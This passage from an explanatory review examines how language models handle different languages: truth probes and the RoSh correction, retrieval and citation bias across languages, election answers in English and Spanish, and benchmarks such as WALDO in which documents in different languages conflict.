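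| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.885 | 0.935 | 0.879 | 0.931 | 0.889 |
| DeepSeek 67B | 0.875 | 0.942 | 0.861 | 0.891 | 0.872 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.879 | 0.948 | 0.865 | 0.935 | 0.883 |
| Average | 0.870 | 0.935 | 0.823 | 0.910 | 0.859 |

The probe scored higher than the model's own answers in every case. The gap was largest for Llama 3.2 3B in Arabic, where the model scored 0.523, close to guessing, and the probe scored 0.871. On average, the models scored 0.046 lower in other languages than in English. The probe also scored 0.026 lower, which suggests that the activations contain less information about truth outside English. The remaining 0.021 (the figures are rounded) was lost between the activations and the answer, on top of the 0.066 lost there even in English.

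The extra loss comes mostly from small models. The loss in other languages exceeded the English loss by 0.087 for Llama 3.2 3B and 0.060 for Mistral 7B, but by only 0.002 for Qwen 2.5 32B and 0.001 for Llama 3.3 70B. DeepSeek 67B lost less in other languages than in English.

This loss also differs from the one in the Toronto example, because the models answered with the English words TRUE and FALSE in every language and did not have to translate their answers into Arabic or Chinese. Information can apparently fail to reach the output even without that step.

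The researchers' correction, RoSh, assumes that the model represents truth in every language, but in some languages along a different direction from the one its output step uses. Suppose the model represents each claim as a vector of two numbers and the output step uses only the first. In English, true claims are at (2, 1) and (2, −1) and false ones at (−2, 1) and (−2, −1), so the first number separates them. In Arabic, true claims are at (4, 7) and (6, 7) and false ones at (4, 3) and (6, 3), so they are separated by the second number, which the output step doesn't use. Subtracting the Arabic average, (5, 5), and rotating clockwise by 90 degrees moves all four claims to their English positions.

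RoSh does the same with real activations:

corrected h = (h − average for the language) × R + average for English

R is the rotation that best matches 750 claims to their English translations. RoSh applies this formula to the last token before the answer, at up to three layers, without changing the model's weights. Fitting R does not require knowing which claims are true, but the researchers used that information to choose the layers.

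The correction closed 75% of the gap with English on average and raised accuracy in the other languages from 72.7% to 75.7%. Of the claims that models judged correctly in English, the share they misjudged in another language fell from 15.7% to 12.3%. The Arabic score on Llama 3.2 3B rose from 0.523 to 0.841. On KLAR, the method also raised the accuracy of three models with 8 billion parameters by an average of 5.6 points in four other languages.

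To check that the rotation caused the improvement, the researchers matched claims with the wrong English translations. The average score in other languages fell to 0.621, compared with 0.820 for the uncorrected models in the same test. A random rotation gave 0.658. An ordinary linear map, which can stretch and flatten the vectors as well as turn them, gave 0.786 when fitted to the right pairs.

These controls show that the match between translations matters, but not that the whole gain comes from repairing a loss specific to languages other than English. Llama 3.3 70B had almost no such loss, yet its score rose by 0.018. Mistral 7B reached 0.896 in Portuguese, well above its 0.834 in English. In these cases, the correction probably also recovers some of the information that models lose in every language.

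The probe scores may overstate how much the model encodes about truth, because a probe could learn patterns in the dataset, such as some cities appearing mostly in true claims. The gains from RoSh are better evidence that the model held usable information, because the model's own output step produced the improved answers.

A software fault almost led to a false finding about DeepSeek 67B. The first tokenizer used with the model silently deleted all text in non-Latin scripts, so the model received the same empty prompt for every claim in Arabic, Chinese and Russian. It scored 0.501 in Chinese, which looked like a complete failure to judge the claims, but scored 0.855 with a working tokenizer.

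### Larger, closed and reasoning models

Most of these experiments used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and all except Anthropic's used open-weight models. Outside researchers cannot inspect the activations of closed commercial models, so they sometimes study a small open model instead. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that two commercial models' English and Swahili replies differed in meaning for more than 55% of matched prompts. The models might represent different concepts in each language, or represent the same concepts and express them differently. To find out which, the study applied the logit lens to Qwen 2.5 3B, but a model that small may share less between languages than the commercial models do.

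Results from Ahmad and colleagues and from Anthropic suggest that some of these problems shrink as models grow. Reasoning may change them further. The experiments on recall and on judging claims tested answers that models gave immediately. A model that reasons in English first can write "Ottawa" in its reasoning and then translate the word, which is already in its input. Llama-3.2-3B was much better at this kind of translation than at recalling the answer directly in another language.

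## Finding and citing documents in other languages

When a model can take the answer from a document, it does not have to recall it. Language can still affect whether the search step ranks the right document highly enough to pass it on, and whether the model then uses it. The documents in this section agree with one another. Contradictory documents raise further problems, which the WALDO benchmark tests.

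### How search compares texts

The vectors that represent the question and the passages come from an embedding model. The search step usually ranks passages by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction:

similarity of q and d = (q · d) ÷ (length of q × length of d)

Developers train embedding models on questions paired with passages that answer them, so texts with related meanings get similar vectors. But the vectors also encode the text's language. Suppose each vector has three numbers: how much the text is about visas, how much it is about embassies, and its language (1 for English, −1 for Arabic).

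| Text | Vector | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| English question about visas | (2, 0, 1) | – |
| Arabic passage about visas | (2, 0, −1) | 0.60 |
| English passage partly about visas | (1, 1, 1) | 0.77 |
| Arabic passage partly about visas | (1, 1, −1) | 0.26 |

The English passage ranks first, although the first Arabic passage fits the question better. If the search covered only Arabic passages, the language number would lower every score and the right passage would still come first. Real vectors often have about a thousand numbers, and usually no single one represents language.

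### A mixed Arabic and English collection

Amiraz, Fyodorov and colleagues (2025), in *The Cross-Lingual Cost*, found this pattern in two collections from United Arab Emirates government websites, the first containing 390 laws and the second travel advice. Every document existed in both languages. The researchers randomly chose which version of each document to keep and which language to ask each question in, so neither language had better documents or easier questions. The system retrieved 20 passages, a second model picked the best five, and Qwen-2.5-14B answered from those.

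The table shows the results for the laws with two embedding models, BGE-M3 and Multilingual-E5-Large. "Found" means that at least one of the 20 passages contained the answer.

| Question | Document | BGE-M3, found (%) | BGE-M3, answered correctly (%) | E5, found (%) | E5, answered correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | Arabic | 92 | 67 | 88 | 67 |
| Arabic | English | 89 | 68 | 51 | 38 |
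| English | Arabic | 56 | 30 | 41 | 22 |
| English | English | 86 | 68 | 88 | 70 |

E5 did much worse whenever the question and document were in different languages, while BGE-M3 had trouble only with English questions about Arabic documents. The pattern was the same in the travel collection, but the drops were smaller. A failed search also seems to be worse than no search. When the search missed the relevant passage, about 10% of answers about the laws were right, compared with 27% when the model had no documents. Some of that difference may be because the search fails more often on difficult questions.

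When Amiraz and colleagues restricted each search to the language of the document that held the answer, the differences between language combinations almost disappeared. The embedding models could therefore match an English question to the right Arabic passage, but they ranked it too low when the search also included English passages. Retrieving ten passages in each language raised the overall success of the search by 3 to 5 points for BGE-M3 and about 20 points for E5. It is less clear how many passages to retrieve per language when a collection has many languages, or far more documents in one language than another.

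### When the same passage exists in several languages

A preference for the question language does less harm if the collection holds the same passage in that language. *MLAIRE* (Jang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 search models on such collections and measured how often the version in the question language scored higher than all its translations. In one collection, every passage existed in 12 languages, so a model that ignored language would rank that version highest about 8% of the time.

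| Search model | Question-language version ranked highest (%) | Ranking quality, all languages (nDCG, %) |
|---|---|---|
| Multilingual-E5-Large | 99.9 | 69.9 |
| BM25 | 98.8 | 23.3 |
| Llama-Nemotron-Embed-1B | 84.1 | 94.6 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 76.5 | 92.4 |
| BGE-M3 | 64.4 | 88.1 |
| PPLX-Embed-4B | 51.5 | 94.9 |
| LaBSE | 24.0 | 64.7 |

nDCG is higher the closer the relevant passages are to the top of the results, whatever their language. BM25 doesn't use embeddings. It counts the tokens that a passage shares with the question, so it finds few translations.

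All 33 models favoured text in the question's language, but many of the best ones did so far less than E5. Jang and colleagues suggest that training data may explain the difference. E5's developers paired questions with passages in the same language, while the developers of Qwen3-Embedding and Llama-Nemotron included pairs in which the question and passage were in different languages. Jang and colleagues present this only as a hypothesis, because the models also differ in size, design and much else.

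Across the 33 models, those that more strongly preferred documents in the question's language tended to have lower nDCG scores (a correlation of −0.40 in this collection). nDCG counts all 12 language versions of a passage as relevant, so a model scores lower when it ranks the foreign versions low. A lower score therefore doesn't mean that the model fails its users. E5 placed the question-language version among its top 20 results for 99.9% of questions.

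Jang and colleagues consider the preference useful because people can read and check a source in their own language. In the Arabic and English collection, where each document existed in only one language, the same preference caused the answer to be missed when it was in the other language.

### Does search favour English?

Rerankers, the models that re-score the first search results, also favour some languages. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *All Languages Matter*, searched Wikipedia in 13 languages and found that a common reranker took 60% to 70% of its five selected passages from English and the question language combined. They then had models answer from the best passages in each language separately and, for each question, kept the answer that best matched the correct one. Llama-3.1-8B's average score rose from 48.9 to 63.6 out of 100, which suggests that the reranker had missed useful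 passages in other languages. But keeping the best of several answers would raise the score even if language made no difference. A fairer baseline would divide the same passages into random groups and select the best answer in the same way.

English may also dominate the results because more of the evidence is in English. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied a similar set of questions in *Enhancing Multilingual RAG Systems with Debiased Language Preference-Guided Query Fusion*. English Wikipedia contained the reference passage in 73% of cases, while six other editions each contained it in 0.5% to 1.4%. These figures probably miss suitable passages in the other editions, because the reference passages come from a dataset built on English Wikipedia.

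Park and colleagues used a regression to remove the effects of collection size, the location of the evidence and the topic's local language. For Korean questions, this lowered the preference score for English documents from 44.4 to 37.7 and raised the score for Korean documents from 42.2 to 43.4. However, the question language had the highest corrected score for only four of eight languages, and English still came first for questions in French, Italian and Spanish. Their conclusion that search models mainly favour the language of the question therefore seems too strong.

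The random assignment in the Arabic and English study avoids this problem, so the study gives better evidence that search models themselves favour some languages. It also shows that the direction of this preference depends on the model, since BGE-M3 handled Arabic questions about English documents well.

### Citing the right document

The language of a passage still affects the answer after the model receives it. Jang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B the passage that contained the answer, either in English or in the language of the question. When the question was not in English, the English passage led to fewer correct answers and many more replies in the wrong language. These results overlap because the study required an exact match with the reference answer, so "Germany" would count as wrong if the reference was "Deutschland".

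Ki, Carpuat and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Linguistic Nepotism* by having models output only a document's number. They started with 270 English questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", each with an average of 3.5 relevant web documents. OpenAI's o3 wrote a short report on each question, citing documents by number. The researchers kept a statement only if at least two of three other models picked the cited document as its best support and a separate classifier judged that the document supported it. This left 792 statements.

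Six open-weight models then received the question, the documents and one statement followed by an opening bracket, and had to supply the number of the document that supported the statement. Google Translate had translated that document, and everything else was in English.

| Language of the cited document | Gemma-3 27B | Llama-3.3 70B | Qwen-3 14B | Llama-3.1 8B | Qwen-3 8B | Aya 23 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
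| English | 86.2 | 85.9 | 83.0 | 67.4 | 62.6 | 60.0 |
| Spanish | 80.2 | 76.0 | 77.4 | 62.1 | 51.9 | 49.1 |
| French | 79.0 | 77.4 | 76.0 | 62.9 | 48.4 | 48.5 |
| Russian | 77.1 | 74.5 | 74.8 | 62.1 | 50.4 | 48.1 |
| Chinese | 75.4 | 74.1 | 73.5 | 59.9 | 49.2 | 46.3 |
| Korean | 77.5 | 69.2 | 70.3 | 61.7 | 49.7 | 42.2 |
| Arabic | 78.4 | 67.3 | 72.6 | 59.5 | 47.6 | 43.2 |
| Bengali | 77.9 | 68.8 | 65.4 | 56.6 | 41.3 | 27.2 |
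| Swahili | 74.0 | 67.3 | 54.7 | 53.0 | 30.4 | 22.4 |

The figures are the percentage of correct citations. Every model did best with English documents, and every difference from English was statistically significant except French for Llama-3.1 8B. On average, accuracy was 8 percentage points lower than English for Spanish and 24 points lower for Swahili.

Translation reduced accuracy the most for all six models when the cited document was in the middle of the input. Models often use the middle of a long input less well than its beginning or end.

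Some of the errors were probably answers that weren't valid document numbers. When the researchers allowed only valid numbers, Aya's accuracy for Swahili documents rose from 22.4% to 47.2%, but this was still far below the 81.7% for English ones. The same change lowered Llama-3.3 70B's accuracy for English documents from 85.9% to 51.0%. Removing invalid options should never turn a right answer into a wrong one, so something else probably differed between the two tests.

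When the question was in another language, models tended to favour documents in that language. Ki and colleagues translated the questions and generated new reports from the translated documents. In 28 of 48 combinations of model and language, accuracy was highest when the cited document was in the question language and the others were in English. For Swahili questions, Gemma-3 27B cited correctly 89.6% of the time in this arrangement and 83.6% when every document was in English. The translations were therefore readable enough to help. However, the statements in the new reports probably shared names and phrases with the translated documents, which would make them easier to match to their sources. Language made less difference in the larger models.

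### Preference or poorer reading

Ki and colleagues interpret their main result as a preference for English. But a model that understands Swahili less well than English would also cite Swahili documents less accurately, and a bad translation would have the same effect.

One of their additional tests helps to separate these explanations. They translated all the documents into the same non-English language and left only the question and statement in English. Averaged over the six models and eight languages, the loss of accuracy shrank from 13.1 points to 9.0. A preference for English documents cannot explain the remaining 9 points, since none of the documents were in English. Possible causes include poorer reading, translation errors and the difficulty of matching an English statement to foreign text. The other 4 points, about a third of the original loss, depend on the presence of English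 documents and could reflect a preference for them.

Within each language, automatic quality scores for the translated documents had almost no correlation with citation accuracy. But bad translation can greatly reduce accuracy. When the researchers used a different translation model, whose Arabic was much worse, Llama-3.3 70B's accuracy for Arabic documents fell from 67.3% to 21.1%.

It is unlikely to explain everything, though. In another test, Llama-3.3 70B wrote reports from documents originally in Chinese, Persian and Russian. The reports scored higher when all the documents had been translated into English than when the documents in one of those languages were left untranslated. The English versions worked better even though they were translations.

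Ki and colleagues also tested whether language could outweigh relevance. They used 231 English questions, each with one relevant document and one on a similar topic that did not help answer it. The table gives the percentage of correct citations. Where a document was translated, the percentage is an average over eight languages.

| Model | Both in English | Only the relevant document translated | Only the irrelevant document translated |
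|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 94.4 | 94.2 | 96.6 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 83.1 | 77.2 | 91.7 |
| Aya 23 8B | 73.6 | 69.5 | 83.0 |
| Qwen-3 14B | 96.1 | 92.2 | 97.2 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 94.4 | 89.6 | 96.5 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 97.4 | 94.7 | 98.4 |

Translating the relevant document lowered accuracy by 3.6 points on average, or about eight questions out of 231. Accuracy rose in 6 of the 48 combinations, although the paper describes the drop as consistent. For example, Llama-3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 94.4% to 97.4% when the relevant document was in Swahili. Four models still cited the right document about 90% of the time or more, so the paper's conclusion that models "frequently" cite irrelevant English documents is too strong for them.

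This test does not settle whether the cause is preference or poorer reading, because both would produce the same results. A model that reads Swahili poorly will miss some relevant Swahili documents and be less likely to select irrelevant ones. A more direct test would first check that the model can answer the question from the Swahili document alone. It would then supply the same document in both languages and record which version the model cites.

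### Election questions in English and Spanish

*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, found a large gap between commercial chatbots' English and Spanish answers to questions that people might ask before voting. The researchers collected 2,400 answers about US elections in June 2026 by asking six models 20 questions about each of ten states in both languages, with web search enabled. The models were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark.

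Three-quarters of the questions were about practical matters such as registration, identification and voting by mail. Analysts compared the answers with official information and rated 71% of the English ones and 55% of the Spanish ones as accurate and complete. About 64% of this gap came from answers that were correct but incomplete or unclear, for example because they left out a deadline. Outdated or wrong answers rose from 12% in English to 18% in Spanish. The share of complete answers about whether people can vote by mail was 42% in Spanish, 35 percentage points lower than in English. Spanish answers were about as long as English ones, so the omissions were not due to shorter answers.

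GPT-5.5 fell from 89% in English to 82% in Spanish, and Muse Spark from 61% to 38%. Gemini was the second most accurate model in English but lost more than 20 points in Spanish, so high accuracy in English did not guarantee a small gap. Each model answered each question once, so the figures for single models are rough, but chance is very unlikely to explain a 16-point difference between two sets of 900 answers. Absolute accuracy may be higher in other states, because the researchers favoured states with recent rule changes or disputes. They tested five of the models through developer interfaces, which can behave differently from the consumer apps.

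The models cited a similar mix of government, non-profit and other sources in both languages, which suggests that much of the loss happened when they used the sources. But de la Fuente and colleagues sorted sources by type, not language, and two government pages can differ in how much detail they give.

Language may also affect whether a model searches at all. Only a third of the practical answers without citations were complete, and among those in Spanish, fewer than one in ten were. The study's other questions contained false or misleading claims about elections. About one in six Spanish replies to these questions had no links, compared with 3% of English ones. The models still rejected the claims in 91% of English replies and 89% of Spanish ones. Many of the claims were well known and widely fact-checked, so searching may have been less necessary.

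The answers predate a change to ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), by October ChatGPT was drawing on voting information from the non-profit Democracy Works "across languages" in the US.

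## When documents in different languages disagree

A knowledge gap between two articles need not affect the answer, because the model can use whichever article has the fact. If the articles contradict each other, the answer depends on which one the model follows, unless it reports both versions.

### How WALDO works

The WALDO benchmark, which Ki and colleagues built from Wikipedia, tests both cases with nearly 12,000 questions. They started with edits made since 2020 to the French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Bengali editions. Using fixed rules and GPT-5.6 Terra, they selected the roughly 0.3% of edits that added a fact still present in the article but missing from its English counterpart. GPT-5.6 Terra then wrote matching questions and answers about each fact in the source language and in English.

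To create a conflict, GPT-5.6 Terra also put an altered version of the fact into the English article. For example, the Japanese article on the cartoon character Cinnamoroll gives 3 March 2023 as the launch date of an official YouTube channel, while the altered English article gives 7 April. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, answered each question from the altered article to confirm that the article supported the new answer.

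Each tested model received both articles in random order and had to answer in one sentence, citing one article. Ki and colleagues then asked the same question in the other language and changed nothing else. After they removed questions that a model might answer from memory, between 968 (for GPT-5.5) and 5,129 (for GPT-4o) remained. GPT-5.6 Terra judged whether each answer matched the version in the source-language article, and the researchers compared the two question languages:

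preference gap = share matching when asked in the source language − share matching when asked in English

When the articles disagree, a model that always followed the article in the question's language would have a gap of 100 points. A model that always followed the Japanese article, or picked one at random, would have a gap of about zero.

### Missing facts and conflicting facts

The table gives the share of answers that matched the source-language article, averaged over the five source languages.

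| Model | English article lacks the fact, asked in source language (%) | English article lacks the fact, asked in English (%) | Articles conflict, asked in source language (%) | Articles conflict, asked in English (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.0 | 78.1 | 82.4 | 13.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 86.4 | 74.3 | 68.8 | 16.0 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 70.2 | 52.0 | 63.3 | 11.0 |
| GPT-4o | 97.8 | 92.3 | 69.5 | 18.8 |
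| GPT-4.1 | 98.8 | 95.3 | 80.0 | 28.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98.0 | 96.0 | 75.6 | 27.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 98.5 | 97.2 | 81.7 | 29.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.7 | 98.4 | 89.5 | 21.2 |

When the English article merely lacked the fact, the larger models usually found it in the other article. GPT-5.5 did so 98% of the time even when asked in English. The three small open-weight models had gaps of 12 to 18 points. Aya Expanse, which its developers trained specifically for multilingual use, had the largest gap.

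When the articles conflicted, every model mostly followed the one in the question's language, and the average gap was 55.7 points. GPT-5.5 had almost no gap for missing facts, but its gap here was the second largest, at 68 points. This means that changing only the question's language changed its answer to at least 68 of every 100 questions. It also cited the source-language article for 90% of questions in that language and the English article for 80% of English questions.

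Both articles were in the input each time, and the language of the question is not evidence of which one is right. A model could reasonably favor one article, for instance if a Korean article about a Korean politician seemed better informed, but that reason would apply whatever language the question was in.

The gap did not clearly depend on how much text exists in a language. For GPT-5.5, it ranged from 61 points in French to 76 in Korean. Ki and colleagues did find such a pattern in the probability that the three open-weight models assigned to the source-language answer, where the gap was 28 points for Bengali and 13 for French. However, a model asked in English is less likely to answer in Bengali whichever article it follows, and two of the three models had a probability gap of 8 to 9 points even when both articles agreed. The judged answers are therefore better evidence.

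### Checking other explanations

In the main test, the altered fact was always in the English article, so models might have followed the source-language article for another reason, such as the alteration reading unnaturally. Ki and colleagues therefore swapped the versions, putting the original fact in the English article and the altered one in the source-language article. GPT-5.5 then gave the original version for 76.5% of English questions and 20.4% of source-language questions. The gap reversed for all eight models and was between 45 and 65 points, so models followed the article in the question's language, whichever article had the original fact.

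In another control, both articles contained the same fact. The gap was about 2 points or less for every model except Aya Expanse, which did 12 points better in English. Difficulty answering in one of the languages therefore cannot explain the large gaps when the articles disagreed.

The result also held with more documents. For 100 questions, the researchers added two web pages in each language, found with OpenAI's search tool. With six documents, the gaps were still 44 to 68 points when the documents conflicted.

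They then looked for other causes in the three open-weight models:

- **Training.** Models see more text in which a question and its answer share a language, so they might find an answer less surprising when the question and document match. This was usually true of the altered English answers, but rarely to a statistically significant degree, and the results for source-language answers were mixed.
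- **Similarity.** A question might resemble the article in its own language more closely. Of 30 correlations between this similarity and the model's citations, five were significant.
- **Length and order.** Two of 15 correlations with article length were significant, and none of those with article order.
- **Local topics.** The gap was not significantly different for questions tied to the source language's culture or region.

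The paper's main text reports no significant associations, but its appendix contains a few. Some of the samples must also have been small, because even a correlation of −0.32 was not significant, so these tests could have missed a moderate effect. Still, the articles stayed the same when the question's language changed, so their length, order and topic could have made the gap larger or smaller but could not have produced it by themselves.

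The reason models do this remains unclear. A question may share more words with the relevant sentence in its own language, which would make that sentence easier to find. The similarity test would probably miss this because it compared the question with whole articles. Ki and colleagues reduced the gap by switching off certain parts of a model or retraining it, so reading two languages does not inevitably cause the behaviour.

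### Invented facts in a news collection

Östling and Kurfalı (2026), in *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, varied the language of the evidence as well as the question. They assembled collections of real news articles, translated them from English into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish, and inserted invented facts. In one example, which uses a made-up band and made-up singers, an English sentence names John Delcroft as the original lead singer of Cinderfax, and a Chinese sentence elsewhere in the collection names John Ashwren.

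Each collection had a counterpart that was identical except that the two sentences, and the articles around them, swapped languages. If a model answers "Ashwren" for the first collection and "Delcroft" for its counterpart, its answer matches the Chinese version both times. If it answers "Delcroft" both times, something other than language determined the answer, such as the position of the sentence or the name itself.

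The researchers tested 12 models, from Yi 1.5 9B to GPT-5.2, on 240 such pairs in each of five question languages. This gave 1,200 comparisons, or 2,400 replies, per model and collection size. The prompt ended with an instruction to give only the person's full name.

With collections of about 1,000 words, GPT-5.2 gave only one name in each of its 2,400 replies. No model gave both names more than 23 times. With 25,000 words, GPT-5.2 gave both names 13 times. The models did much the same when both sentences were in one language, so the failure to mention a conflict is not specific to multilingual text.

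### How often language decided

Östling and Kurfalı's conclusion that factors other than language decided at least 90% of cases appears to rest on an arithmetic error. They divide the count for one language pair by 1,200, the number of comparisons for all ten language pairs. The correct total is 120, because each language pair had 24 pairs of collections and five question languages. For English and Russian with 25,000 words, GPT-5 mini chose the English version both times in 93 comparisons and the Russian version both times in 4. That is 97 out of 120, or 81%, rather than 8%.

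The table recalculates the shares from the paper's counts.

| Model | Same language chosen both times, 1,000 words (%) | Same language chosen both times, 25,000 words (%) | Russian's share of its decided comparisons, 1,000 words (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 54 | 54 | 23 |
| GPT-5 mini | 60 | 53 | 9 |
| GPT-5 nano | 52 | 40 | 17 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 16 | 33 | 10 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 48 | 19 | 7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26 | 40 | 21 |
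| Command R7B | 42 | 36 | 39 |
| Ministral 8B | 30 | 31 | 9 |
| Mistral NeMo | 44 | 15 | 3 |
| GLM-4 9B | 43 | 23 | 11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 46 | 32 | 3 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 45 | 10 | 7 |

A model that picked one of the two sentences at random would choose the same language twice in half of the comparisons, so the first two columns do not measure bias by themselves. Bias appears when one language wins much more often than the other. With 25,000 words, of the 302 comparisons that involved English and were decided by language, GPT-5.2 chose English in 273, far more than chance would produce.

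Russian did worst. In a statistical model combining all 12 systems, every other language beat it by odds of more than 10 to 1 in the short collections, even at the lower end of the 95% interval. Östling and Kurfalı argue that poor reading of Russian cannot explain this, because models could retrieve names from collections written entirely in Russian. The three GPT models did so in all 12 attempts in every question language. But Yi 1.5 almost never found the name in long Russian collections, and Mistral NeMo found it only 1 to 4 times out of 12 unless the question was in Russian. Poor reading could explain part of the result for those two models.

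Russian has far more text online than Turkish, so the amount of training text is not an obvious cause either. A non-Latin script is also not an obvious cause, since Chinese did well, especially in the longest collections. Spelling is a possible but untested cause. The paper's Chinese example keeps the names in Latin letters. If the Russian sentences spelled "Cinderfax" in Cyrillic, they would be a weaker match for questions in most of the other languages.

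The patterns were similar in the three Chinese models and the nine from the United States, Canada and France. The Chinese models had somewhat stronger preferences and a weak bias against English, but three models are too few to say much about country of origin.

### Comparing the two studies

Correcting the news experiment's figure of under 10% removes much of its apparent conflict with the 56-point gap in WALDO. The two studies also measure different things.

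WALDO always asks in the language of one of the two articles, but in the news experiment, three of the five question languages match neither sentence. Averaging over all five therefore hides much of the preference for the question's language. For example, with Llama 3.1 8B and 25,000 words, Russian won 96% of the comparisons decided by language when the question was in Russian, and at most 2% when it was in any other language. The other models also tended to favour the question's language, although GPT-5.2 preferred English whatever the language of the question.

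A fixed preference for one language affects the two measures in opposite ways. If a model always follows the English source, its WALDO gap is zero, because changing the question's language doesn't change its answer. In the news experiment, however, the source's language would determine its answer in every comparison that includes English.

The evidence also takes a different form. A WALDO article is about the subject of the question and is entirely in one language, so a model could pick the matching article and take the answer from it. In the news experiment, each version is one sentence in an article about something else, surrounded by articles in both languages, so other factors, such as the names used, could have more influence on the answer. According to Östling and Kurfalı, earlier work found that models prefer some invented names over others, and their experiment uses only three surnames.

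Neither the instruction to give only a name nor the low reasoning effort explains much of the difference, because WALDO has similar restrictions. Its prompt requires one sentence and one citation, and the researchers turned reasoning off where they could. Östling and Kurfalı used the lowest reasoning setting and warn that their findings may not hold for the best models at full reasoning effort. These choices probably made one-sided answers more common in both studies.

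WALDO is more relevant to comparing two encyclopedia articles, and the news experiment to searching a large mixed collection, where a model's fixed preferences may matter as much as the user's language.

### When no document matches the question

A model cannot favor the document in the question's language if neither document is in that language. Sharma, Murray and Xiao (2025) tested this case in *Faux Polyglot*. They wrote documents about a fictional festival and a fictional war, in two versions that differed in their facts or took opposite sides. They used machine translation to produce each version in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Arabic. Older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, then answered 43 questions using one document of each version.

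Across all combinations, 42% of answers came mainly from a document in the question's language and 30% from one in another language. About 9% drew on both documents and 20% on neither. When the documents contradicted each other on the fact in question, 35% of answers followed the question-language document and 12% the other. When only one document had the fact, the shares were almost equal (41% and 40%). WALDO later found the same contrast between conflicts and missing facts in newer models.

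When no document was in the question's language, models used English ones most often:

| Language of the document | Answers based on it (%) |
|---|---|
| English | 49.3 |
| German | 44.5 |
| Chinese | 42.1 |
| Hindi | 40.8 |
| Arabic | 39.8 |

Sharma and colleagues conclude that models default to high-resource languages. English clearly leads, but Chinese, Hindi and Arabic are within about 2 points of one another, with standard errors of roughly 1 point. Poorer translations into Hindi or Arabic could also lower those languages' shares. The Russian result suggests that the pattern does not hold for every high-resource language.

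The model may also never see the conflict if the search step returns documents in only one language. In a separate test of that step, 68% of the top ten documents were in the question's language, although only about a fifth of the collection was. A user who asks in Hindi, for example, might get an answer based entirely on the Hindi version.

### Reporting the disagreement

A good answer to the Cinnamoroll question, whether asked in Japanese or English, would give both dates and their sources: "The Japanese article gives 3 March 2023 and the English one gives 7 April 2023, and neither shows which date is right." If one source is clearly more reliable, the model can favour it and explain why, but that choice shouldn't depend on the language of the question.

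Many tests, including the two main studies, leave no room for an answer that mentions both versions. One of the prompts in *When Abundance Conceals Weakness* (2026), which also studies conflicts between languages, tells the model to output only the name of an entity. WALDO does not count how many answers mention both versions, so its results show which article models follow when they have to be brief, not how often they would mention the conflict without being asked.

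Östling and Kurfalı therefore repeated part of their experiment without the instruction to give only a name. With short collections, GPT-5.2 gave both names in 1,113 of 3,000 replies (37%), up from almost none. So the instruction had suppressed many good answers, but GPT-5.2 still gave only one name in the other 63%. GPT-5 nano gave both names in 12% of replies with short collections and 0.4% with long ones. These figures include collections in a single language.

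Asking for balance may not help much. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) measures whether an answer acknowledges conflicting evidence. It splits the answer into separate claims and checks each against every document. A claim counts as conflicted if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. For example, "Everyone should be vaccinated" is conflicted if some documents list medical exceptions, while "Most people should be vaccinated, but there are exceptions" is not, because a document that supports either part counts as support.

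In one test, three models answered 100 contentious questions, such as whether infinite scrolling is good web design, using web pages that took different sides. Between 51% and 54% of the models' claims were conflicted. Two prompts that asked for more balance each lowered this share by less than 2 percentage points for GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano. For Qwen3-32B, one prompt lowered it by 2 points and the other raised it by 2. The claims were not usually against the weight of the evidence, though. For GPT-5.4 Mini, an average of only 15% of the documents that took a position on a claim contradicted it. The test did not vary language, and it asked about matters of opinion rather than disputed facts such as dates.

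A very small model can fail to report conflicts between documents even when directly instructed to. In *Hidden Commitment*, Assefa and Cho (2026) gave a Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters 1,500 questions, each with two documents that supported incompatible answers. The prompt told it to describe any disagreement before answering. It acknowledged the conflict in 35.3% of cases and left it unresolved in 22.4%. In most of the other cases where it acknowledged the conflict, it presumably still chose one answer. When one document dated the first Pokémon game to 1996 and the other to 1989, it answered 1989 without mentioning the disagreement.

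Assefa and Cho examined the model's activations to find out whether choosing a version and reporting the conflict are separate processes. The clearest signal of which document the model would follow appeared at layer 13 as it wrote the answer. The best signal of whether it would mention the conflict came from layer 17, before the answer began. Changing the first signal could switch the answer from one document to the other. Changing the second, together with a related signal for leaving the question open, made the model acknowledge the conflict in 46 of 109 cases where it had ignored it. In at least some of those cases, the model had apparently encoded information about the disagreement without reporting it. The steering results for reporting conflicts come from this one model, so larger models may work differently.

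## When the training text tells a different story in each language

If a model learned one account of an event from Chinese text and another from English text, and it answers without documents to compare, it may give one account to users who ask in Chinese and the other to users who ask in English, without indicating that another account exists. The training text covers the event in both languages, so the difference isn't caused by a fact missing from one of them.

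Only some of the resulting differences are errors. If a model gives different death tolls for the same air strike in Hebrew and Arabic, at least one is wrong. But two accurate answers about a government can differ only in emphasis, for example if one starts with economic growth and the other with censorship. Other questions, such as who invented the radio, have no agreed answer. Italians usually credit Guglielmo Marconi, and Russians credit Alexander Popov.

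### State-scripted text in training data

Waight, Yang and colleagues argue in *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, May 2026) that governments that control the press in their own language also influence the models trained on it, including American models they cannot regulate. The paper combines six studies, five of them about China.

| Study | What the researchers did | What it can show | Models |
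|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searched an open training set for text from state media | How common such text is | None |
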